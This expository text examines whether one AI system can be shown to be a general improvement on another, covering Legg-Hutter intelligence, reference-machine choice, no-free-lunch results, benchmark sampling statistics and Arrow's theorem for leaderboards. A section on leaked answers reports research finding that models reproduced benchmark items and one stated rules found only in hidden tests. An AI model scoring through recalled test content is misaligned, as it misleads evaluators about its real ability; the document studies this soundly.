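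Legg and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, Υ, because the theorem assumes a uniform weighting and theirs isn't uniform. Agents' average scores therefore don't have to be equal. But the weights depend on K, which no program can compute, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition rather than a test, and suggest estimating it by trying an agent on many randomly generated environments.

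### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The formula has one free choice, the reference machine. In the toy world with eight answer keys, suppose one machine prints the key YYY when it runs the one-bit program 0, and needs a four-bit program for any other key. YYY then has a weight of 1/2, and every other key has a weight of 1/16. The successor, which answers yes, yes, yes, gets a weighted total of about 2.06, and the predecessor, which answers yes, yes, no, gets about 1.63. On a second machine, the program 0 prints YYN and every other key needs a four-bit program, so the predecessor gets about 2.06 and the successor gets about 1.63.

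Real machines can't differ this freely, because each can run the other's programs with the help of a translator. If the translator is 10 bits long, switching machines changes an environment's weight by a factor of at most 2^10, or 1,024. Leike and Hutter note that when a learner based on the universal prior predicts a computable sequence, switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. But a factor of 1,024 can easily reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

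Bill Hibbard showed in 2009 how much the choice of reference machine can affect scores. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) restates his result that, for any environment e and any small number ε, some reference machine gives every agent π a score between V(π, e)/2 and V(π, e)/2 + ε. One way to build such a machine is to give e a one-bit program and make all other programs very long. If e is chess, Deep Blue scores higher than the basic learner on this machine.

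This result revives the argument from dominance. Suppose the predecessor beats its successor by 0.1 in a single environment. If e is that environment and ε is 0.01, the predecessor leads overall by more than 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Any successor that behaves differently loses in some environment, so some reference machine ranks its predecessor higher, and no successor can come out ahead on every machine. Under the universal prior, "better in general" therefore has a meaning only once someone has chosen a machine.

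Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of weights can bring any computable policy's score as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the policy is to do nothing. Their "dogmatic prior" gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Suppose total reward is at most 1, and all other environments together have 0.01 times the weight of this one. An agent that departs from the policy can then expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, following it is the best choice. The agent then never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards, so experience doesn't correct the mistake.

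The same paper shows that the best agent for one reference machine can do very badly on another. *AIXI*, a theoretical agent, always takes the action with the highest expected reward under its universal prior, so no agent scores higher on AIXI's own reference machine. But another machine's prior can put nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first action gives 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

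The choice of machine can even bring back the no-free-lunch result, in which all policies tie. Suppose agents live for m steps and choose between two actions at each step. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that uses the first m bits of each program to determine, step by step, whether to swap the agent's two actions. All 2^m settings of those bits have equal weight, so every sequence of actions, and therefore every policy, has the same expected reward.

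The machine that produces the tie looks suspiciously unnatural, because it has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude as unnatural. With the figure of 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction must include a description of the favoured policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter add that requiring short translators only moves the problem, because one must still choose the machine the translators start from. They also report that Markus Müller's 2010 search for a natural machine failed.

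Υ is still meaningful. Two people who agree on a machine will agree on which of two policies scores higher, if they can work it out. But agreeing on a machine is like agreeing on how to weight the tests in an index.

### The case for favouring simple patterns

A weighting that depends on a machine can still be much more sensible than equal weights. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argued in 2013 that a bias towards simplicity would let a single learning algorithm succeed on every problem that has some structure, with no knowledge of the problem's field. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues looked for such a bias in neural networks. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training. Those models are now several generations old, so the experiments don't measure current systems.

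In search problems, simplicity helps less. Tom Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2014 that some search algorithms do better than others on average under a universal prior, and they also derived limits on the advantage. One obstacle is that a needle in a haystack is easy to describe. Suppose exactly one of N points is good. For a machine that knows N, the statement "only point i is good" takes about log₂ N bits plus some constant c, so each of these N functions has a weight of at least 2^(−c)/N. Together they have a weight of at least 2^(−c), however large N is. As Igel and Toussaint's formula implies, every algorithm averages (N + 1)/2 checks over these functions. Its expected number of checks under the whole prior is therefore at least

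2^(−c) × (N + 1)/2.

If c is 10, that is about 488 checks for a million points and 488,000 for a billion. The search time still grows in proportion to the number of points, as it does for an algorithm that checks them blindly.

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues made the most ambitious case for simplicity by defending *Solomonoff induction*, the uncomputable mixture of all computable predictors that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. They accept that "simple" can stand for almost any preference, because one can always invent a language in which the favoured patterns have the shortest descriptions. They therefore replace simplicity with *accessibility*, which depends on what the learner already has. *Hamlet* is long, but it is highly accessible to a computer that can fetch it from the internet with one short command, unlike a stranger's private files.

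Formally, they attach a store of all the learner's existing information to the reference machine and measure program length on the two together. If the learner has access to a more suitable machine, the store already contains a description of it, so the choice of the original machine matters much less. The learner's total log loss then exceeds that of any rival predictor by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's program but not in the store.

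For example, suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses. A rival with the results written into its program loses nothing, while the learner loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's program contains 1,000 bits about the outcomes. If a rival's only advantage is a method that takes 300 bits to describe, it can lead by only about 300 bits plus the constant, even over a billion observations.

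The guarantee holds for every sequence, even one built by Putnam's method, on which the learner always guesses wrong. A fair-coin predictor loses exactly 1 per bit on that sequence, and the learner's total loss can exceed the coin's by at most a constant. The learner's probabilities must therefore move towards one half, where each wrong guess loses only slightly more than the coin does.

This is a strong argument about prediction, but it doesn't resolve the problem with Legg-Hutter intelligence. In the theorem, the data don't depend on what the learner predicts, so a bad guess causes a single loss and doesn't affect the next observation. An agent's bad action can cut it off from all later opportunities. The dogmatic prior works only because the agent avoids the actions that would test the threat. The bound also doesn't show which of two ordinary systems is closer to Solomonoff induction.

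The bound supports short programs as a starting point for predicting unknown data. It also doesn't imply that simple tasks matter more than complicated ones, because how much a gain on a task should count depends on what people want.

### Tasks that nobody needs done

The approach that restricts the class of tasks starts from an objection to the argument from dominance. That argument builds a task on which the successor loses by rewarding whatever the predecessor does. Nobody needs a system to copy its predecessor, so failing at this task shouldn't count against the successor.

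The complaint is fair but hard to turn into a rule. The losing environment consists of one history and one rewarded action, without reference to the predecessor, so someone who had never heard of either system could have written it. In the toy world, the key YYN matches the predecessor's answers exactly, but those may also be the right answers. A ban on tasks that the predecessor does perfectly would exclude every task on which it was simply correct. Whether a task counts therefore has to depend on something other than which system wins it.

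Weighting tasks by simplicity doesn't reflect how much they matter to people. "Press the left button first" takes a few bits to describe, while a realistic simulation of medical diagnosis might take millions. An environment that needs even 1,000 extra bits has 2^1,000 times less weight, so a universal prior gives almost no weight to most of the work that people want done. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score on their intelligence measure, Υ, would have to do well in most simple and moderately complex environments, and that such a flexible agent would have many uses. That is plausible for scores near the top of the scale, but it gives little reason to think that a small rise in Υ makes a system more useful.

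Others appeal to usefulness. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose that AI should aim to learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to learn tasks outside the human range "that have utility". They added this condition to exclude a possibly infinite set of useless tasks. They say they haven't defined utility precisely, and mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates. Either criterion would exclude a task that rewards wrong answers from a calculator, but the two would classify many other tasks differently, such as unpaid care for a relative.

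A sensible class of tasks can also remove some conflicts without anyone judging what is useful. Suppose one user wants a one-sentence answer and another wants every detail. No policy can satisfy both if neither says so, but a single system can do well on both if each request states what the user wants, because the histories then differ. The environments in Leike and Hutter's proof conflict because they look identical until the decisive action. So one policy can be best on every task in a class only if tasks that have looked the same so far never require different actions. Real instructions often meet this condition, though far from always.

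### Chollet's human-centred generality

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed choosing the tasks by reference to people. Yampolskiy (2021) quotes the proposal at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how unfamiliar the new situations are. A system with *local* generalisation handles expected variation within one task or a well-defined set of tasks. *Broad* generalisation handles surprises across a wide category of related tasks. *Extreme* generalisation extends to the whole space of tasks that fit within human experience. Chollet calls this last degree generality, in a deliberately limited sense that takes human cognition as the frame of reference.

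Chollet places *universality* beyond generality, to cover any task that one could practically tackle in our universe. This is still narrower than "every possible problem" in the no-free-lunch theorem, because the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment in which the relevant problems are very unevenly distributed.

Human ability depends on how a task is scored. In the travelling salesperson problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of points. According to Chollet, people do much worse when the sign of the score is flipped and they have to find the longest route through the same points. They then do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Unlike policies that ignore the reward, people change their behaviour when they hear the new goal, but they have more talent for one goal than for the other.

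Counting only tasks that humans can do gives an evaluator a starting point, and it excludes the strangest tasks for a reason that doesn't depend on the systems being compared. But it also excludes tasks that people value and can't do themselves. Yampolskiy lists several that machines could already do by 2021, such as estimating someone's age from an image of the retina and recovering passwords from the sound of typing. A successor that improved only on tasks like these would get no credit. This restriction also doesn't set the weights. If a system gets better at mathematics and worse at writing, the evaluator still has to decide how much each counts.

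### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun of New York University and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, disagreed publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun holds that it is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, describe the exchange in their February 2026 paper.

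Hassabis and Elon Musk, who backed him, describe the brain as general in the way a Turing machine is, in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". This view does not imply that a person performs well in all computable environments, which universal intelligence would require.

LeCun had held the opposite view for years. Yampolskiy quotes LeCun's 2020 remark that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and a thought experiment from 2019. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and the visual cortex relies on nearby fibres carrying nearby parts of the image. LeCun imagines a device that reconnects these fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is certain that a person would never learn to see as well as normal, even if they had worn the device since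 infancy.

This is an intuition, not an experiment, but it is a good example because the task isn't absurd. A computer could probably recover much of the original order by tracking which fibres tend to be active together. Weighting tasks by simplicity wouldn't give this one negligible weight either, because "shuffle the fibres at random" is a short instruction, even though any particular order of a million fibres takes about 18 million bits to write down.

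In the 2026 paper, LeCun's side replies to Hassabis that it isn't obvious brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and that even if they are, finite memory, time and attention still limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The arithmetic supports this. A yes-or-no question with 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 possible inputs, so storing an arbitrary answer key takes about 10^30 bits, more than any brain or existing computer could hold.

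But if every physical system is specialised in this sense, the argument is weaker, because calling a system specialised doesn't distinguish a chess program from a person who can learn chess, medicine and plumbing. Hassabis's definition does distinguish them, but it assumes unlimited time and memory, which nobody has. The two sides disagree mainly about which definition is useful, and neither definition settles whether one system is a general improvement on another.

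Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that AI developers should favour specialised systems. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it. They point to AlphaFold, which made large gains by concentrating on protein structures, and to *negative transfer*, in which training on several tasks at once makes a model worse at some of them. They conclude that predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

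Tasks often don't need separate shares of energy, contrary to what the energy argument assumes. For example, a short program for addition solves infinitely many sums. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so the disagreement is about how much structure useful tasks share. The no-free-lunch theorem can't settle this, because weighting all tasks equally amounts to assuming that they share no structure.

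*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a forum post critical of the no-free-lunch argument, compares the theorem's setting to guessing a function that someone made by rolling dice, which is nothing like carrying out a plan or inventing a technology. A commenter adds that an intelligence only needs to work in this universe, not in all possible ones. Yampolskiy cites related work by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because physics favours simple kinds of data.

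Another forum post, *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, concedes that on a fixed budget, one can probably build a specialist that beats a general system at any given task. But the advantage may be small, and some tasks have a ceiling, such as arithmetic, where accuracy can't exceed 100%. A larger budget also makes it possible to combine the specialists into a single system. A commenter replies that a chess program gains a lot from a stored table of good openings, and that no system can store such a table for every possible game. A general system could work out the table after hearing the rules, but it would have to do the computation then.

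Yampolskiy overstates what combining specialists can do by claiming that a system that can choose among many algorithms escapes the no-free-lunch theorems. A rule for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm, so when all tasks are weighted equally, it performs the same on average as every other algorithm. Combining specialists helps because real problems contain information about which specialist to use.

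Even if the case for specialisation is right, it compares a generalist with a specialist. Someone replacing one general system with another wants to know whether the new one is better, and they can't learn that from the fact that a specialist is better than both at protein folding.

### Majumdar's theorems on generality

Majumdar gives two theorems to support the claim that generality is undefined without a task distribution. The first, on the relativity of generality, considers an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent can pass a test of generality if all the probability is on the first task, but fails if it is all on the second. The proof is incomplete in places, because Majumdar's definition also requires practice on earlier tasks to improve later performance, which a high score alone doesn't show. But the main point holds for any pass mark based on how often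 an agent succeeds.

Comparing two systems requires less than Majumdar demands. The successor described earlier scored 55, 55 and 20 on three tasks, while its predecessor scored 50 on each. If the third task has weight w, the successor's average lead is 5(1 − w) − 30w, or 5 − 35w, which is positive whenever w is below 1/7, about 14%. People who disagree about the exact distribution can therefore agree that the successor is better, as long as none of them gives the third task more than 14% of the weight. Majumdar's framework allows for this because it permits a stated range of distributions instead of a single one.

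The range of task distributions can't include every possible one. Majumdar shows that an agent's lowest average over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on that task. By the same reasoning, a successor is at least as good as its predecessor under every distribution only if it is at least as good on every task.

Majumdar claims more in the second theorem, on *fragility*. The definition of generality includes *breadth*, which requires the agent to reach a set score on all but a fraction δ of tasks, weighted by probability. Majumdar concludes that if an agent fails even one task, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy its generality. The size of a change is the largest amount by which it alters the probability of any set of tasks.

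The proof doesn't support that conclusion. It mixes the original distribution with a share η of some task that the agent fails, so the agent now fails at least η of the time. That breaks the breadth requirement if η is larger than δ, a condition the theorem states. But the definition fixes δ above zero. If the agent may fail 5% of tasks, η must be more than 5%, which isn't arbitrarily small.

Smaller changes may do no harm. An agent that fails 2% of tasks when the limit is 5% stays within the limit after any change of up to 3 percentage points. In general, an agent with failure rate f and limit δ can withstand any change of up to δ − f. Only an agent exactly at the limit can lose its breadth through an arbitrarily small change. A later theorem, on robustness, contains a similar error. Its proof treats a requirement as broken when any positive share of tasks suffers, although the requirement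 allows some share to suffer. The final step needs 1 to be no greater than 1 minus the allowed share, which is false unless that share is zero.

Much of the apparent fragility comes from using a pass mark. An agent whose failure rate rises from 4.9% to 5.1% of tasks no longer counts as general, though its performance has hardly changed. Average scores change more gradually. If scores run from 0 to 1, a change of size η in the distribution moves a system's average by at most η and the gap between two systems by at most 2η. A successor that leads by 0.05 under one distribution therefore still leads under any distribution that differs from the first by less than 2.5 percentage points.

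## What scores on one benchmark or several can show

Nobody can run a system on every task in a distribution, so evaluators estimate its average score from a benchmark. Even if they agree on how much each task counts, they need a reason to think that scores on the tested tasks predict scores on the rest.

### Matching any score without reading the questions

A single fixed test can't provide that reason by itself. An environment is *deterministic* if the same actions always lead to the same observations and rewards. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) proved that for every agent A and every deterministic environment, there is an agent B that ignores all its input and still earns the same total reward as A.

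B replays, in order, the actions A took in a single run. Both agents take the same first action, so the environment responds to both in the same way. Each later action and response then matches too, until the end of the run.

A benchmark that always asks the same questions in the same order is an environment of this kind. A fixed list of letters can therefore match the best score any system has achieved on a multiple-choice exam. Alexander concludes that no single environment is a good measure of intelligence, because by that measure every agent would be exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores its surroundings.

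The lemma rules out a guarantee, but a high score can still be strong evidence. If nobody has the answers yet, the only way to get a good list of them may be to build a system that can solve the problems.

Real tests also have features that the lemma leaves out. Shuffling the questions defeats B, which cannot identify the question it is answering. A system that has memorised the answers can still match them to the shuffled questions, so some testers keep their questions secret. NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a programme that tests AI models on unseen data in a closed-off environment.

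Random sampling also makes it hard to score well with a fixed list of answers. Suppose a test draws ten yes-or-no questions from a huge pool in which half the answers are yes. Any list chosen before the draw gets five right on average, and all ten right about once in 1,024 tests. Some list would score full marks on the questions drawn, as the lemma implies, but nobody could have picked it in advance except by luck. Writing questions after a system is finished also protects against memorised answers, though not against practice on very similar questions.

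### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the tests used to evaluate them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four *base models*, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of them. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, along with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in the OpenBookQA benchmark.

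ERNIE averaged 85.2 over 20 benchmarks, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. That correction is probably too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. ERNIE may therefore not be the weakest model, but its original five-point lead is no longer good evidence that it is the strongest.

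The same researchers also tested finished agents on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of those tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. But on another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

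A model could guess standard vocal ranges from general knowledge, so one example is weak evidence. The comparison with the older Kimi K3 is stronger evidence. While solving tasks normally, the newer model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and the older model did so on 1. Part of the newer model's advantage on that benchmark may therefore come from recall.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that leaked test questions can inflate scores without changing the order of a leaderboard. If leaks add five points to both systems' scores, the gap between them is still right. But the comparison can mislead if one system has seen more of the test than the other. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and found signs of contamination in 13.8% of them. They estimated that contamination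 raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. If only one system benefited by that much, a two-point gap could be reversed.

New questions reduce the problem of memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which three leading models had to guess missing parts of questions, which should be hard for a model that hasn't seen them. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove memorisation.

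A benchmark can also mislead even when nothing has leaked, because its checker may be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a panel of software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

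These figures imply that the best system passed many of the broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a system that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4%. Some of those passes may come from tests that accept incomplete work, and others from recall or lucky guesses about requirements the task never stated.

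OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that also has faults. An earlier audit of Verified found material flaws in 82 of 138 problems, or 59.4%. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite the audit as part of a case that general intelligence in machines is impossible. But according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the auditors picked problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are still about 16% of the 500.

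### What a random sample certifies

Now suppose nothing has leaked and the checker works. A tester draws 1,000 tasks independently at random from a task distribution and gives each one to both the predecessor and the successor. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the successor's average is 0.10 higher, or 10 points on a 100-point scale.

For each task, subtract the predecessor's score from the successor's. The result lies between −1 and 1. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. For numbers in this range, the probability that the observed gain exceeds the true gain by t or more is at most

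e^(−nt²/2),

where n is the number of tasks. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √(2 ln 20 / n) = √(2 × 2.996 / 1,000) ≈ 0.077.

The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of overstating the gain by 7.7 points or more, whatever the two systems and the distribution. Subtracting 7.7 from the observed 10 points gives a lower bound of about 2.3 points on the true gain, at 95% confidence. The 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular successor is better.

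This certifies improvement, but only on average and only over the distribution that the tester sampled. Even a perfect record wouldn't certify dominance. If the successor did at least as well as its predecessor on all 1,000 tasks, the tester could conclude, with 95% confidence, that it loses on no more than about 0.3% of the distribution, or up to about 3,000 times in a million uses. A system that lost more often would very probably have lost at least once in the test.

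Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for the greatest possible spread in the results. Suppose the successor wins by a full point on 20% of tasks, loses by a full point on 10% and ties on the rest. The usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of about 2.8 percentage points, which puts the gain at 7.2 percentage points or more. With 1,000 tasks, that figure is probably close.

The tasks also have to be independent. Programming benchmarks often take many tasks from the same software projects, and related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones. If the 1,000 tasks were 100 groups of ten near-copies, the tester would have only 100 independent results, and Hoeffding's margin would grow to 24.5 points.

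It is seldom clear whether published scores are meant to apply beyond the benchmark. NIST's *New Report* on *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the evidence didn't establish that the higher-scoring model was better at questions of that kind.

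### When the tasks change, or the test picks the winner

Landgrebe and Smith object that test results assume a fixed distribution. They argue that if a system meets a different distribution after its release, even excellent test results provide "no guarantee as to future performance". That is right if the distributions could differ by any amount, but if the difference is limited, part of the guarantee can still hold.

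Changing a share η of the distribution lowers the average gain by at most 2η, so at least 1.13% of the distribution must change to erase the guaranteed gain of 0.0226. Changing 0.5% lowers the gain by at most 0.01, which leaves at least 0.0126.

The 1.1% figure describes the worst case, in which tasks that the successor wins by 1 are replaced by tasks that it loses by 1. If typical tasks were instead replaced by tasks on which the two systems tie, the successor's lead would shrink by only about a tenth of a point. The test results don't show which change will happen. A company that expects a new type of request to make up 2% of its work would need to test the systems on those requests, or know something else about them, before relying on the guarantee.

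Using a test to choose between candidates also makes the winner's score weaker evidence of improvement. Suppose a developer builds 100 candidates, tests them on the same 1,000 tasks and releases the one with the highest score. The winner is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. If each candidate independently had a 5% chance of a result that overstated its gain by 7.7 points, the chance of at least one such result would be 99.4%.

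Candidates tested on the same tasks don't have independent luck. The standard correction works however their results are related, because the probability that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. It divides the permitted 5% equally among the 100 candidates, allowing each one 0.05%. The margin becomes

t = √(2 ln 2,000 / 1,000) ≈ 0.123,

or 12.3 points. The observed gain was only 10, so this method certifies no improvement at all.

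The result is still evidence of improvement. With the same mix of wins, losses and ties as before, the bell-curve approximation gives a margin of about 5.6 points for the best of 100, which leaves 4.4 of the 10 points observed. A longer test also helps. Certifying any improvement from an observed gain of 10 points with Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 tasks for a single candidate and 1,521 for the best of 100. Alternatively, the developer can test the winner again on 1,000 new tasks. The new results played no part in choosing the winner, so the margin goes back to 7.7 points.

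An outsider can make this correction only if the developer discloses how many candidates there were. Without that number, the outsider doesn't know whether to subtract 7.7 points or 12.3. Landgrebe and Smith cite research by Singh and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. The research found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best one's result.

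### Majority votes among benchmarks

Testing on several benchmarks covers more kinds of work, but someone then has to combine the results. Counting wins can fail with only three systems and three benchmarks, even though it seems to avoid the need to choose weights.

| System | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 80 |

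If system A beats B on benchmarks 1 and 3, B beats C on benchmarks 1 and 2, and C beats A on benchmarks 2 and 3, then each system loses to another on two of the three benchmarks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785.

A series of updates can do worse than go round in a circle.

| Version | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 | 80 |
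| First update | 81 | 81 | 60 |
| Second update | 82 | 61 | 61 |
| Third update | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Each update beats the version before it on two of the three benchmarks, but the last version is 18 points worse than the original on all three. A developer who accepted every update that won on most benchmarks could end up with a much worse system, because that rule counts small wins and large losses equally.

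Cycles do occur in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for them in older MMLU results, treating each performance measure as a voter. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Searching combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

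Searching deliberately for cycles makes them look more common than they are. Across nearly 199,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when all three measures were of accuracy, but in only about 81% of cases when one was of accuracy and two were of efficiency.

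Gordienko and colleagues also describe conditions that rule out cycles when the number of voters is odd. One is *single-peakedness*, which means that the systems can be arranged along a line, perhaps by size, so that each measure has one best system and the rankings fall with distance from it on each side. A tester can check for these conditions before relying on a vote. The three systems in the first table fail this check because each comes last on some benchmark, which can't happen to a system in the middle of the line.

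### Environments as voters

Cycles illustrate a more general result that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Alexander applies it to intelligence by treating environments as voters. Each environment ranks three verdicts on agents A and B: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal. An environment in which A earns more reward ranks the verdict for A first, equality second and the verdict for B last. If the two earn the same reward, equality comes first.

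A voting rule combines all these rankings into one, and Alexander asks that it have two properties. *Unanimity* means that if one verdict ranks above another in every environment, it also does so in the final ranking. *Independence* means that the final order of two verdicts depends only on their order in each environment. Arrow's theorem states that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, the only rules with both properties are *dictatorships*, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. Here, a dictatorship means judging every agent in one environment, which has the problem already shown by Alexander's lemma.

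The theorem doesn't hold for infinitely many voters. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that the rules with both properties then correspond to *ultrafilters*. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are winning blocs, subject to four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc is also one.
- For every set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.
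- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

The last condition prevents cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and those shared environments also form a winning bloc. Ordinary majorities violate this condition. In the first table, A beats B on benchmarks 1 and 3, and B beats C on benchmarks 1 and 2. The two majorities share only benchmark 1, which is a dictator if it counts as a winning bloc by itself. With finitely many voters, shrinking the blocs this way always ends with a single voter.

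With infinitely many environments, the shrinking need not end, and there are *free* ultrafilters, which have no dictator. But a finite winning bloc would still shrink to a dictator, so no finite set can be a winning bloc under a free ultrafilter. If each environment appears only once among the voters, the results on any finite benchmark therefore don't affect the outcome. A successor could win in a million environments and still rank below its predecessor, and reversing all million results would not change the ranking. Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can give a concrete example of a free ultrafilter. Alexander calls the resulting comparisons purely theoretical, and they don't help in interpreting a benchmark.

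Alexander cautions that Arrow's theorem assumes a voter's choice in one election doesn't restrict its choice in another, but environments' votes are connected. An environment that gives A more reward than B, and B more than C, must also give A more than C. Other voting rules might therefore exist, although Alexander conjectures that this loophole would be difficult to exploit.

When one successor is compared with one predecessor, only three of the six possible orders of the verdicts occur, and a majority vote on those three can't produce a cycle. Arrow's theorem is therefore no obstacle to making that comparison by majority. The difficulty arises when the verdicts on several pairs have to be consistent with one another.

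Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, stated Arrow's theorem for benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. They focused on leaderboards that rank models by *win rate*, the share of pairings with other models that a model wins across all tasks. Win rates avoid cycles and dictators, so by the theorem they must violate independence.

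Their example ranks three models on nine tasks. The order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks; 2, 3, 1 on three; and 3, 1, 2 on two. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 pairwise wins each, and model 3 has 7. With a fourth model added, the orders become 1, 2, 4, 3; 2, 4, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2, 4. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, though no result among the original three has changed. Model 2 leads because it beats model 4 on every task, while model 1 loses to model 4 on three.

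Later work found the same effect in real scores. On MMLU's world history questions, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of them, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Whether a new model ranks above its predecessor on such a leaderboard may therefore depend on which other models are listed.

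### Averages and specialisation

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, because they use the sizes of the scores and not just their order. Each system gets one number, so the ranking can't contain cycles, and adding a system doesn't change the other systems' averages. But someone has to choose the weights. In the first table, all three systems average 60 with equal weights. If benchmark 1 counts double, A has 65, B has 60 and C has 55. Doubling benchmark 2 instead puts B first, and doubling benchmark 3 puts C first.

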